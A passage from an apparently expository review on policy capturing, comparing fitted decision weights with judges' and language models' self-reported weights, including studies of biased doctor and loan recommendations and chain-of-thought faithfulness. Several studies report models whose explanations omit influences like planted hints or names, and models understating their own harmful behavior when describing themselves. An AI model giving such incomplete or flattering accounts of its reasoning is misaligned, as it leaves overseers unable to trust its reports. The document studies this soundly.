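Weller and Barkett also had the models label how important each attribute was in each case. Claude Haiku rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases. They contrast this with the fitted weights, which showed that the models relied on protected attributes less than the dataset's equation did, and even less after they were told the equation's weights.

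Claude Haiku's own fitted share for foreign-worker status was .15 without guidance, slightly above the equation's .13, and only .03 with guidance. The "high" labels clearly conflict only with the .03. A label and a standardized weight can also differ without either being wrong, because a label applies to one applicant, while the weight shrinks if few applicants differ on the attribute, even if it matters a lot for those who do.

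When the fitted and stated weights conflict, Weller and Barkett favor the fitted weights and call them "the behavioral ground truth", because they come from a model's decisions and not from its explanations. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that the list of cues and the linear form are their own choices, and that "a different cue design could shift the measured policy". This is hard to reconcile with the word "truth", because adding a cue could change the weights even though the decisions would stay the same. The fitted weights don't depend on a model's honesty, but they do depend on the researcher's choices, so a mismatch with the stated weights could come from an error in either set.

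### Similar weights or similar verdicts

Cosine similarity compares judges' weights without accounting for how the cues correlate across cases. Suppose one judge uses only harm and another uses only intent. Their weights on harm and intent are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine is 0. But if harm and intent correlate at .9, then G, the correlation between the two judges' predictions, is also .9, and the judges would agree on most ordinary cases.

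For two cues on a common scale with a correlation of q, G can be calculated from the weights:

G = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + q × (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + 2q × a₁a₂) × √(b₁² + b₂² + 2q × b₁b₂))

If q is 0, this is the formula for cosine similarity. G would therefore equal the cosine if the cues were uncorrelated and varied equally.

The cosine can also exaggerate agreement. For example, two judges might rate fights in which harm and provocation correlate at .9. The first gives harm a weight of 1 and provocation −.8, and the second gives them .8 and −1. The cosine is .98, but G is only .62. When a fight involves one more unit of both harm and provocation, the first judge becomes slightly harsher and the second slightly more lenient.

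The better measure depends on the claim. A court that wants a model to reach the court's usual verdicts on its usual cases needs G, together with C and the two measures of fit. Someone who asks whether two judges would respond alike if only the applicant's nationality changed needs to compare the weights. But correlated cues make the weights, and any cosine calculated from them, unreliable.

Ridge regression makes policies look more similar when cues are correlated, because its penalty spreads weight across those cues. For the judge who uses only harm and the judge who uses only intent, ordinary regression gives a cosine of 0. A penalty of 0.1 raises it to .57, and a penalty of 1 raises it to .96, although neither judge has changed. Weller and Barkett's cosines come from ridge weights, so they partly depend on the penalty.

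Random errors in the weights, by contrast, usually lower a high cosine, so even a perfect copy of the court would score below 1. A researcher could estimate how far below by splitting the court's decisions in half, fitting an equation to each half, and calculating the cosine between the two sets of weights. Dillion and colleagues did a similar check on their human ratings and found that two random halves of their participants differed by an average of 0.23 points per scenario. Without such a check, it's unclear whether a cosine of .84 reflects any real difference between the policies.

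### Trust in a babysitter

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, compared the policies of people and models without treating either as correct. Five models and about 1,000 people read about someone whose competence, benevolence and integrity were each high or low, and whose age, sex and religion also varied. They decided, for example, how much to lend a friend or how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter, and then rated the person on the three traits. Each model judged 144 descriptions 12 times in each of five scenarios, for 43,200 runs across the five models.

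People and models mostly responded to the traits in the same direction, but the models' decisions usually followed the trait ratings more closely. The table shows the correlations between ratings and decisions in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Judge | Competence | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting a manager | GPT-5 | .64 | .35 | .64 |
| | People | .68 | .53 | .73 |
| Hiring a babysitter | GPT-5 | .83 | .51 | .80 |
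| | People | .48 | .37 | .43 |
| Lending money | GPT-5 | .61 | .13 | .40 |
| | People | .18 | .01 | .11 |

The manager scenario is an exception because people's correlations there were higher than GPT-5's. In the donation scenario, an equation with the traits and demographic details explained almost none of the variance in people's decisions (adjusted R² = .004).

Lerman and Dover conclude that models are more consistent and rigid than people, but their design can't establish this because each person judged only one description. Suppose a friend's competence raises everyone's loan by the same amount, but some people have much more to lend. If competence contributes a variance of 1 to the loans and differences in wealth contribute 4, R² is .2, although every person follows the same rule perfectly. Repeated runs of one model contain no such differences in wealth. Lerman and Dover acknowledge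 this mismatch. To remove it, researchers would have to give each person many descriptions and fit a separate equation to each person's judgments, as Hammond did with the clinicians.

People's ratings of the three traits were also more closely correlated than the models' ratings, which suggests a stronger halo effect in people. Hebrew University's press release about the study, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026), describes the models as scoring traits "almost like separate columns in a spreadsheet", which fits the ratings. But the models rated the traits after making the decision, in the same conversation, which Lerman and Dover note could inflate the results.

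The demographic effects are easier to interpret because the researchers set each person's age, sex and religion themselves. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description, and several also favored Jewish applicants, by $2,000 to $14,000. People showed weaker and less consistent effects. The models' figures may omit part of the demographic effects, since the equations also include each model's own trait ratings. If a model rates a man as more competent than a woman with the same description, the equation counts that part of the man's advantage as an effect of competence, not sex.

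## How well do human judges know their own weights?

When Claude Haiku was guided by the dataset's weights, it often labeled foreign-worker status highly important, although the fitted weight was small. Psychologists who found similar conflicts between stated and fitted weights in people usually concluded that the judges did not know how they decided. That conclusion assumes the fitted weights are correct and the judges could express what they knew. Both assumptions are doubtful, and recent experiments suggest that people know their weights much better than decision researchers expect.

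### Dividing 100 points

A *stated weight* is the importance a judge claims to give a cue, and *self-insight* is the agreement between a judge's stated and fitted weights. Hoffman collected stated weights by asking judges to divide 100 points among the cues. Interviews had been hard to use because few judges were confident about each cue's importance, and some described complicated rules that a researcher would have had to translate into numbers. The judges found the point system easy to understand and were generally satisfied with it.

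Hoffman thought it was probably impossible to establish whether judges describe their own thinking correctly, so he asked only whether the points judges gave each cue agreed with the regression weights. They agreed closely for Judge 18 but not for Judge 15, where the gaps were largest on three of the nine cues. Yet the weighted sum fitted Judge 15 almost perfectly and Judge 18 less well, so a judge can be predictable without being able to describe their own weights.

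Researchers also ask judges to rate each cue's importance separately. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) used both methods with 239 people, who made 14 choices among three hypothetical homes that differed in six attributes, such as commute time and mortgage. Afterwards, the participants divided 100 percent among the attributes and rated each from 1 to 9. Dividing percentages forces people to make trade-offs, which they can avoid in the ratings by calling every attribute extremely important. For each attribute, Cash and Oppenheimer correlated the participants' stated weights with the weights fitted to their choices. Across attributes, the correlations averaged .54 for the percentages and .50 for the ratings.

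### The argument for poor insight

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and reported that judges overstate the importance of minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. Roger Shepard had suggested in 1964 that people may remember considering every cue at one time or another without noticing that they seldom consider more than one or two at once, which would explain the error.

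Judges also seemed to exaggerate the complexity of their rules. Psychologist D, for example, gave too many points to both of the paired cues. Rorer added in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* that a simple linear equation usually predicts a judge's decisions better than the judge can.

The argument from these findings to poor insight needs three premises:

- The fitted weights are the ones the judge used.
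- The points express what the judge knows about those weights.
- The cues are uncorrelated enough for regression to separate their weights.

*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes self-insight studies as comparing two attempts to recover a judge's policy, one by statistics and one by asking the judge. An error in either attempt can produce a mismatch.

### Are the fitted weights the truth?

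A judge can describe a rule accurately, and the description can still fail to match the regression weights. Suppose a judge rates the 25 car stories 0 if harm is 1 or 2, and 10 if harm is 4 or 5. The judge considers intent only when harm is 3, giving 0 for intent 1 or 2, 5 for intent 3, and 10 for intent 4 or 5.

Regression gives harm a weight of 3 and intent a weight of 0.6, with an R² of 0.78. Hoffman's relative weights are 96 percent for harm and 4 percent for intent. The judge might reasonably give intent 20 points out of 100, because intent decides a fifth of the cases. A researcher comparing those points with Hoffman's weights would report that the judge had overstated the weight of a minor cue fivefold.

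Rorer and colleagues programmed a computer with rules much like those that members of an admissions committee described. One rule was to decide by the admissions test if the score was clearly high or low, and otherwise to consider the applicant's grades. In another seemingly complex strategy, a single cue accounted for 84 percent of the variance. So a judge who claims to use several cues in a complicated way may be right, even if a simple equation with one dominant cue predicts the decisions well.

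Fitted weights can also be less stable than the self-reports they are used to check. When Cash and Oppenheimer's participants returned a day or two later and chose among new homes, their stated percentages correlated .76 on average with their earlier ones, but their fitted weights correlated only .47. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of this instability to people's inconsistent choices, because simulated choices that followed each person's earlier preferences exactly gave a correlation of .75.

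They also studied 825 people who chose among jobs, homes, romantic partners or colleges. To estimate how perfect self-knowledge would score, they simulated a chooser for each person who followed that person's stated weights exactly. The average correlation between stated weights and weights fitted to choices was only .59 to .65 for the simulated choosers, compared with .48 to .51 for the real participants. The difference was statistically significant only for homes.

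The gap between real participants and simulated choosers was clearer on another measure, how often the stated and fitted weights predicted different choices. They did so in 14 to 17 percent of the real participants' cases, but in only 6 to 7 percent of the simulated choosers' cases. Some of that gap may come from slips, since the simulated choosers never made any, but some may also come from participants not knowing their own weights.

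This ceiling affects how to interpret *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, which used the same method for choices between schools. The paper found that parents' stated and fitted weights predicted different choices in 16 percent of 2,828 cases, and took this as a sign that parents were choosing by different attributes than they thought. However, if the simulations are a good guide, some predictions would have differed even if the parents had known their weights perfectly.

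### What does a point mean?

A judge whose rule is 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent might give harm 60 points and intent 40, which correctly describes the weights. But Hoffman's relative weights would be the two cues' shares of the variance, 69 and 31 percent, so the judge would seem to overstate intent despite knowing the rule perfectly.

The discrepancy grows with the number of cues. The table shows a judge who uses five uncorrelated cues with equal variance and divides the points exactly in proportion to the weights.

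| Cue | Weight | Points | Hoffman's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 5 | 50 | 78% |
| Intent | 2 | 20 | 13% |
| Each of three minor cues | 1 | 10 | 3% |

The three minor cues get 30 points in total but account for only 9 percent of the explained variance. Slovic and Lichtenstein described this pattern, and here it comes entirely from comparing points with shares of explained variance, which are different quantities. How much of the historical finding this explains depends on which measure of fitted weight each study used. The points and the relative weights correlate at .99, so a researcher who compared only the pattern across cues would conclude that this judge had excellent insight.

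Judges may also be thinking of cases other than the ones they judged when they report their weights. If nearly every story in a sample describes a deliberate act, intent has little effect on the verdicts, but a judge may still give it 40 points because they are thinking of moral judgments in general. Cash and Oppenheimer tried to prevent this by telling participants to report how they had just made their choices, rather than how important the attributes were to them now.

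Two reasonable ways of measuring the same person's weights often give different results. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives .40 to .70 as the benchmark range for correlations between weights measured by different methods. The correlation between parents' importance ratings and their fitted weights averaged .39, just below that range. The study treats this as further evidence of limited self-knowledge, but with a result so close to the benchmark, the difference in methods could explain much of the mismatch between ratings and fitted weights.

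### Can the comparison separate the cues?

When cues are correlated, a mismatch between a judge's stated and fitted weights may only reflect instability in the fitted weights. A judge who correctly claimed to give intent half as much weight as harm would seem mistaken if the fitted weight for intent happened to be 0.

Correlated cues also make it harder for judges to learn their weights from experience. If almost every serious harm a judge sees is intended, the judge's past verdicts would look much the same whether they depended on harm or intent. The judge may still be aware of reacting to the harm, but can't check that impression by reviewing past cases.

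Recent studies largely avoid this problem by varying the attributes experimentally, as Cash and Oppenheimer did with random combinations. Their correlations of about .5 therefore don't come mainly from overlapping cues. The objection is much more serious for older studies that used naturally correlated test scores or patient records.

### Recognizing one's own policy

Judges may know their own policies without being able to put numbers on them. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, Reilly and Doherty (1992) therefore tested whether judges could recognize their own captured policies in a set that included other people's. They did so more often than chance, which suggested more insight than earlier studies had found by comparing the points judges assigned with their fitted weights.

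The judge in the table shows why the two methods can disagree. This judge gave harm 50 points, far below its relative weight of 78 percent. But the judge would easily recognize their own policy if the other policies put intent or one of the minor cues first. To recognize their policy, judges need to know how it differs from other people's, but they don't need to use the point scale the way the researcher does.

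Asking judges to recognize their own policy in a set can be too easy a test. A judge who knows only that she puts harm first could pick the right policy if no other policy in the set does. A stricter test would include other policies that put harm first but differ in how they treat intent. It would also offer more policies, since fewer judges would then be right by luck. If 20 judges guess, about five will be right with four policies to choose from, and about two with ten.

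### General theories in place of inner access

Even a correct report doesn't establish that people observe their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people instead rely on theories, often shared with others, about what would plausibly cause such a choice. In one of the paper's experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason.

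On this view, someone who says that harm matters more than the actor's politeness may be repeating a common belief about morality. They would give the same answer whether or not the belief was true of them, so their stated weights can match the fitted ones without any introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson's article appeared while researchers were returning to methods such as asking people to think aloud, and Slovic and colleagues said it reopened an old debate. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner called the article's review of earlier research selective and argued that its experiments could not rule out that participants were influenced by what they thought was expected of them. They also objected to treating similar answers from participants and outside observers as evidence that participants lacked access to their own cognitive processes. This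 objection seems right, because an observer with a good theory and a person with accurate introspection would also give the same answer.

The stockings experiment also tests something different from the point method, because the shoppers had not been asked to weigh position and may not have known it could matter. People could miss such an influence and still know fairly well how they traded price against quality.

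### Choosing homes and movies

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that people do know their weights. Its three studies, two about homes to rent and one about movies, each recruited 300 people. Each person made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen or a movie's plot and dialogue. Participants knew they should pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

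Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had influenced them. They also reported whether they had used any of three shortcuts: choosing by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting which option was better on an attribute without considering by how much. The researchers fitted equations for an ordinary weighted sum, for each shortcut, and for combinations of the shortcuts. The weighted sum best described only 40 percent of participants, though earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it.

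For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine stated weights and the nine fitted ones. The correlation averaged .80 and .86 in the studies of homes and .57 in the study of movies. About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report. Without such people, the averages were still .75, .82 and .52.

These figures are not directly comparable with Cash and Oppenheimer's .54, which came from comparing people with each other on one attribute at a time. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within each person, so a participant could do fairly well just by knowing what most people want in a home.

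To find out how much such general knowledge could explain, they showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for describing the participant's weights accurately. Observers' average correlations were about .63 for homes and .32 for movies, compared with .80 and .57 for the participants themselves. So shared theories and watching the choices can explain a good part of people's accuracy, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, but apparently not all of it.

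The participants' advantage might still come from memories of earlier choices, or from beliefs about themselves, such as "I would hate a small home". Morris and colleagues doubt this, because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to the participant did no better than other observers. They acknowledge that these findings do not rule out this explanation.

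People knew less about their rules than about their weights. Between 35 and 47 percent correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics measured, including self-rated insight, reliably predicted it.

The stated weights were more accurate than most experts predicted. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher. The decision scientists also predicted that 36 percent of people would report the shortcuts correctly, which was almost exactly right.

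The weights behind moral judgments could well be harder to report. The participants saw every attribute in a table, whereas people who read about a cruel act have to find the cues in the story. People may also prefer not to know, or not to admit, that they judge someone more harshly because of the person's race or sex.

### What a mismatch shows about a judge

How much a mismatch between stated and fitted weights matters depends partly on how well the stated weights predict new verdicts. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, the fitted weights correctly predicted 93 percent of the choices used to estimate them, and the stated weights predicted 82 percent of the same choices. But regression picks the weights that best fit those particular choices, so even a judge's true weights would usually predict fewer of them. The gap alone therefore doesn't establish Rorer's claim that equations describe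 judges better than judges describe themselves.

The choices made a day or two later are a fairer test. The earlier fitted weights predicted 83.6 percent of them, and the earlier stated weights predicted 81.5 percent. The predictions from stated weights relied partly on the fitted equations, which the researchers used to determine which levels of an attribute each person preferred. Even so, people's own accounts of how important each attribute was predicted their choices nearly as well as the fitted weights did.

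Weak evidence suggests that a mismatch can also have practical consequences. In another of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, people chose one of three songs based on descriptions and then listened to all three. Those who chose the song they later enjoyed most did not have significantly better self-insight than the others. Among people who chose a less enjoyable song, larger mismatches were associated with larger losses of enjoyment, but the correlation was only .22, and the researchers had not planned to analyze this group separately.

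A mismatch by itself therefore shows only that the judge's description and the researcher's equation differ. Random inconsistency probably doesn't explain the mismatch for Judge 15, because the equation predicted that judge's estimates almost perfectly. But the nine cues may have overlapped enough for quite different weights to predict the same estimates. If so, Judge 15's own points could have described the policy as well as Hoffman's weights did. Using the points as weights to predict new estimates would have tested this. If the points had predicted much worse than the fitted weights, it would have meant that Judge 15 had misdescribed the policy, either because the judge didn't know it or because the judge couldn't express it in points.

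## Can language models report the weights they use?

When a person's stated weights disagree with a fitted equation, either could be wrong, because nobody knows the true weights. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model by training it to use weights they have chosen and then asking it to report them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). Both models reported their new weights moderately well without being trained to report them.

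### Macbeth's condo

The researchers invented 100 agents, each of which chooses between two options of a different kind. For example, Macbeth chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as a condo's size and ceiling height. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the agent always picked the option with the higher weighted sum. A weight of −80 on ceiling height would mean that Macbeth strongly prefers low ceilings.

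The models learned from 5,000 example choices, 50 for each agent, none of which mentioned the weights. They then made 50 new choices for each agent. The weights estimated from these new choices by logistic regression correlated .84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the policies.

The researchers then showed the models ten more pairs of options per agent and asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without letting them state a choice. The average reported weights correlated .54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for only 25 to 29 percent of the variance in the fitted weights. Some of the unexplained variance may be due to error in the fitted weights, which were estimated from only 50 choices.

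In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. The correct reports gave the intended weights rather than the fitted ones because the fitted weights probably also reflected some of the models' original preferences, such as a preference for large condos. Training on the fitted weights might have improved the reports just by teaching the models to mention those preferences.

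Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with the figure of .80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. But the models' figures pool the weights of all the agents, so similar figures don't necessarily mean similar self-knowledge.

### Why the weights had to be random

The weights were random, so an agent was as likely to prefer small condos and low ceilings as large condos and high ones. A model therefore couldn't describe its own choices accurately just by reporting what most people want in a condo. As a check, the researchers asked the original, untrained versions of the models for their weights, and these reports correlated only .10 and −.01 with the weights that the trained models used. The trained models also couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations.

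A third experiment tested how well the models reported their native preferences, which they had without any training on choices. The models made choices on behalf of 100 new agents, such as choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, and reported their weights before and after being trained on correct reports of the artificial weights. The correlation between reported and fitted weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training also improved reports of native weights.

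This experiment did not use random weights, so a model could report its weights accurately without self-knowledge. A model that assumes Jean Valjean wants a cheap cereal will choose cheap cereals and report a preference for them, and any other model with the same assumption could give the same report. The training may have helped the models express such assumptions as numbers between −100 and 100. Comparing each model's choices with another model's reports would show how much of the .71 depends on self-knowledge.

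Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that even the reports about random weights may not come from introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught the model to choose low ceilings and to report that Macbeth likes them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, and that accurate reports alone can't establish this. A correct stored description would be useful enough for policy capturing, but it could go out of date if the model's policy changed.

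### Choices built to be additive

The agents' choices came from weighted sums, so the researchers knew their equation had the right form and could check its weights against the intended ones. They can't do either with a model's own moral verdicts. If a model multiplies harm by intent, no single number is the correct weight for intent, so an accurate report would have to describe the rule.

Like the people choosing homes, the models saw a short list of labeled attributes, and weights on such attributes are probably easier to report than the weights behind a moral verdict. There was also little to distort their reports of a preference for low ceilings. But a model may have learned to describe itself as fair, which could distort its reports of how much someone's sex or nationality affects its judgments.

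### Accurate choices without accurate reports

A model can learn a policy long before it can report it accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment with the openly available Qwen3 models. After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's fitted weights correlated .82 with the intended weights, but its reported weights correlated only about .25 with its fitted weights. After 3,000 steps, the fitted weights correlated .92 with the intended weights, and the reported weights correlated .83 with the fitted weights, still without any training on reports.

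The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Two of them gave reports that correlated negatively with their fitted weights, and the researchers could not explain why. A model's good performance on the choices is therefore no evidence that it describes them accurately.

### The doctor's name

Researchers more often ask a model to explain a choice than to list its weights, and such explanations can leave out factors that influenced the choice. In Gillani and Baig (2026), *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, six small openly available models and GPT-4o-mini recommended one doctor from each list of five invented family doctors and gave a reason of one or two sentences. The doctors' ratings, fees and other attributes varied at random, and their names suggested a gender and an ethnicity.

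| Change | Effect on the chance of being recommended | Share of reasons mentioning the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 | +31.4 points | 57–91% |
| Fee from $90 to $190 | −20.0 points | 42–56% |
| First to last place in the list | −6.2 points | at most 4% |
| Man's name to woman's name | +2.5 points | at most 0.03% |
| White name to South Asian name | +2.9 points | at most 0.03% |

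Names suggesting a Hispanic or Black doctor also raised the chance of a recommendation, by 2.8 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. The effects of names were small, so we wouldn't expect most explanations to mention them. But on average, two and a half of the five doctors in a list had women's names, and a woman's name raised a doctor's chance of being recommended by 2.5 points. So in at least 6 of every 100 lists, the recommended doctor was a woman who would not have been chosen with a man's name. Complete explanations would have mentioned gender in about 6 percent of cases, about 200 times as often as these did.

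One of the study's checks failed, because the models also favored some names over others that suggested the same gender and ethnicity. The effects may therefore come partly from the particular names used, not only from the gender and ethnicity they suggested. Even then, the names influenced the recommendations in a way the models did not include in their reasons.

We can't infer from these omissions what the models would have reported if asked directly about gender. They may have left it out because a reason of one or two sentences has room for only the main considerations, or because they had learned not to mention it. Direct questions can also produce the opposite mismatch, as with Claude Haiku's labels for foreign-worker status.

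### Describing one's own tendencies

Language models' descriptions of their general behavior also poorly predict what they do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about typical assistant behavior, such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. Each model answered each of the 300 items 30 times. The study compared these answers with 151 people's ratings of replies the models had written to everyday prompts.

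Across five traits, the correlation between models' self-descriptions and human ratings averaged .09. It was highest, at .40, for how much unrequested material a model adds. It was −.14 for cautiousness, even though people rated that trait most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

The study tests tendencies rather than weights, and it compares models with one another. A model might accurately report that it gives harm more weight than intent but be unable to report whether it is more cautious than other models. Two models could also behave alike but use the questionnaire's five-point scale differently.

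*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) avoids the second problem by comparing each model's behavior across situations. One of its nine evaluations measures how often a model gives in when a user objects to its correct answer, with separate rates for law, physics and other subjects. The models predicted their own rates for each situation. Averaged over the evaluations, the predictions had a correlation of .04 with the actual rates. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24.

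Even that improvement did not come from self-knowledge. When the researchers asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was .28. The average of what other models predicted about themselves did better still, at .35. Asking models about themselves mainly lowered their estimates of harmful behavior, by 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general.

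These results are compatible with the much better ones for Macbeth's condo. Plunkett and colleagues gave each model dozens of examples of a precise policy that it could not have guessed from common sense. A model's ordinary tendencies come from much broader training, which may never have linked those tendencies to how it describes itself. Without a comparison like Blandfort and Pawar's, a researcher could easily mistake a model's general knowledge of AI assistants for knowledge of its own weights.

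### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not fully reveal the weights they use. Researchers often test it by checking whether it mentions a planted hint. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used such tests and found that models' explanations could leave out the features that had biased their answers.

Later models acknowledge hints more often in some tests, but the rates vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier evaluations found rates as low as 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In a keyword analysis of openly available models, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore miss most of the hints' influence.

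How often a model's reasoning and answer diverge also depends on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 models had followed a hint. The reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4 percent of cases overall, ranging from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

A high acknowledgement rate is still weak evidence that written reasoning describes a model's policy. Young's other study found that the rate depends on the scoring method, and these tests concern only a single planted influence. A model could mention both harm and intent every time without revealing how much weight it gives one relative to the other.

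### When the report and the equation disagree

Suppose a model's fitted weights for the car stories are 6 for harm and 4 for intent, but the model says that a point of either counts equally. There are several possible explanations:

- The model's report is wrong, and harm really does count for more.
- The fitted weights are wrong, perhaps because the cues overlapped or the equation had the wrong form.
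- The model produces its reports and its verdicts by different processes, so nothing keeps them in agreement.

A researcher can test the fitted weights against the reported weights by changing the stories. If harm goes up by one point and intent goes down by one, the fitted weights predict that the rating will rise by 2, and the reported weights predict no change. If ratings across many stories change by about the amount one set predicts, that would be evidence against the other set. Any other result would suggest that both sets are wrong, or that the model doesn't combine the cues by adding them.

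In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) ran a similar test on non-moral choices. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or software tools described by four attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. Logistic regressions predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices on new cases. In 61 percent of cases, the attribute a model named was the one that contributed most according to the regression.

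In some of these mismatches, two attributes contributed almost equally. The models named a different attribute 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap between the top two, and 11 percent of the time in the quarter with the largest gap.

Freedman and Toni then took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the attribute favored by the regression changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the attribute the model had named. Giving both options a medium level of the attribute instead produced a similar difference. Some changes were probably random, but random changes should affect both figures about equally. So in these disagreements, the regression was better than the model's own report at identifying what mattered, although the named attributes often mattered too.

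This kind of test can't show whether reports and choices come from different processes, because a report can be correct without having the same source as the choice. A researcher could test for a shared source by changing the model's policy, without training it on reports, and checking whether its reports change too. The models in Plunkett and colleagues' first experiment passed this test, at least partly. Blandfort and Pawar's result was less encouraging. They trained models on records of the models' own behavior, which changed that behavior, and the models then partly described how they had behaved before the training.

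Atkinson and colleagues tested whether a model's choices and its reports rely on the same parts of the model. They made 32 pairs of models that chose almost equally well but differed greatly in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to choices and to reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the others. This is good evidence that choices and reports rely on some of the same parts in the accurate group, but the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify an individual model.

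A model that misreports its weights may also still have the relevant information. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers interfered with the internal computation of eight models and asked them whether anyone had done so. The models' answers were no better than guessing, but simple classifiers fitted to their internal states detected the interference with at least 75 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. By analogy, a model could have a usable internal representation of how strongly harm affects its verdict and still be unable to put it into words.

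### Reports about moral judgments

No published study appears to have used these methods to test whether a model can report its moral weights. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) collected self-reported weights by asking models to name up to five morally relevant features of a story and divide 100 points among them, much as Hoffman asked human judges to do. To check whether those points match the weights a model uses, a researcher would also need the model's verdicts on many stories in which the same features vary.

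Other studies give reasons to doubt that a model's moral explanations describe its policy. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages in a theory of moral development, whatever the dilemma. Some of the models chose actions that did not fit these justifications. When a model gives the same principled explanation for every verdict, the explanation reveals little about what would change the verdict.

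Asking for reasons can also change the verdict. According to *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models that reasoned before deciding appealed more to duties and rules than models that decided first, which appealed more to consequences. Yet the models that reasoned first were also more likely to save a group over an individual. A researcher who asks for weights and verdicts in the same conversation may therefore measure a different policy from the one the model follows when it only gives verdicts.

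Mayne and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, measuring how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its other choices. The explanations helped least on Moral Machine dilemmas, where they removed 6 percent of the observers' wrong predictions, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes cases. For all Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen3 models, explanations of moral choices made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased wrong predictions by about 30 percent.

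The datasets differ in difficulty and in other ways, so this gap doesn't prove that models are especially bad at explaining moral choices. Inconsistent answers also limit how much any explanation can help. The study did not fit weights to the moral choices, so it can't show whether a misleading explanation misstated the weights or left out a cue.

Researchers could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' method to moral judgment by training a model on the verdicts of imaginary judges with random weights for harm, intent and other cues. But about half of these judges would approve of an act more when it did more harm. A model might not learn such a policy, or might learn it but still report conventional moral weights. Researchers could instead give every judge weights with the usual signs and vary only their sizes. Common sense would then be enough to predict the signs, but not whether a particular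 judge cares more about harm or intent, so researchers would have to score the models on the sizes alone.

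## What tests would show that the captured policy is the one the model uses?

Nobody chose the weights behind a language model's ordinary moral verdicts, so a researcher can't compare a captured policy with a known correct one. The researcher can only test what else would have to be true if the captured policy were correct. The claim that the policy predicts the model's verdicts needs the least evidence, and the claim that it describes how the model reaches them needs the most.

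Take two judges who rate the 25 stories about the damaged car. The *adding judge* follows the rule 10 + 6 × harm + 4 × intent. The *scaling judge* cares more about intent as the damage grows, and not at all about the intent behind a scratch:

wrongness = 28 + 2 × intent × (harm − 1)

Regression gives both judges the same captured policy, with weights of 6 for harm and 4 for intent. R² is 1 for the adding judge and 0.87 for the scaling judge, a difference that run-to-run variation in the ratings could easily hide.

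### Predicting new cases

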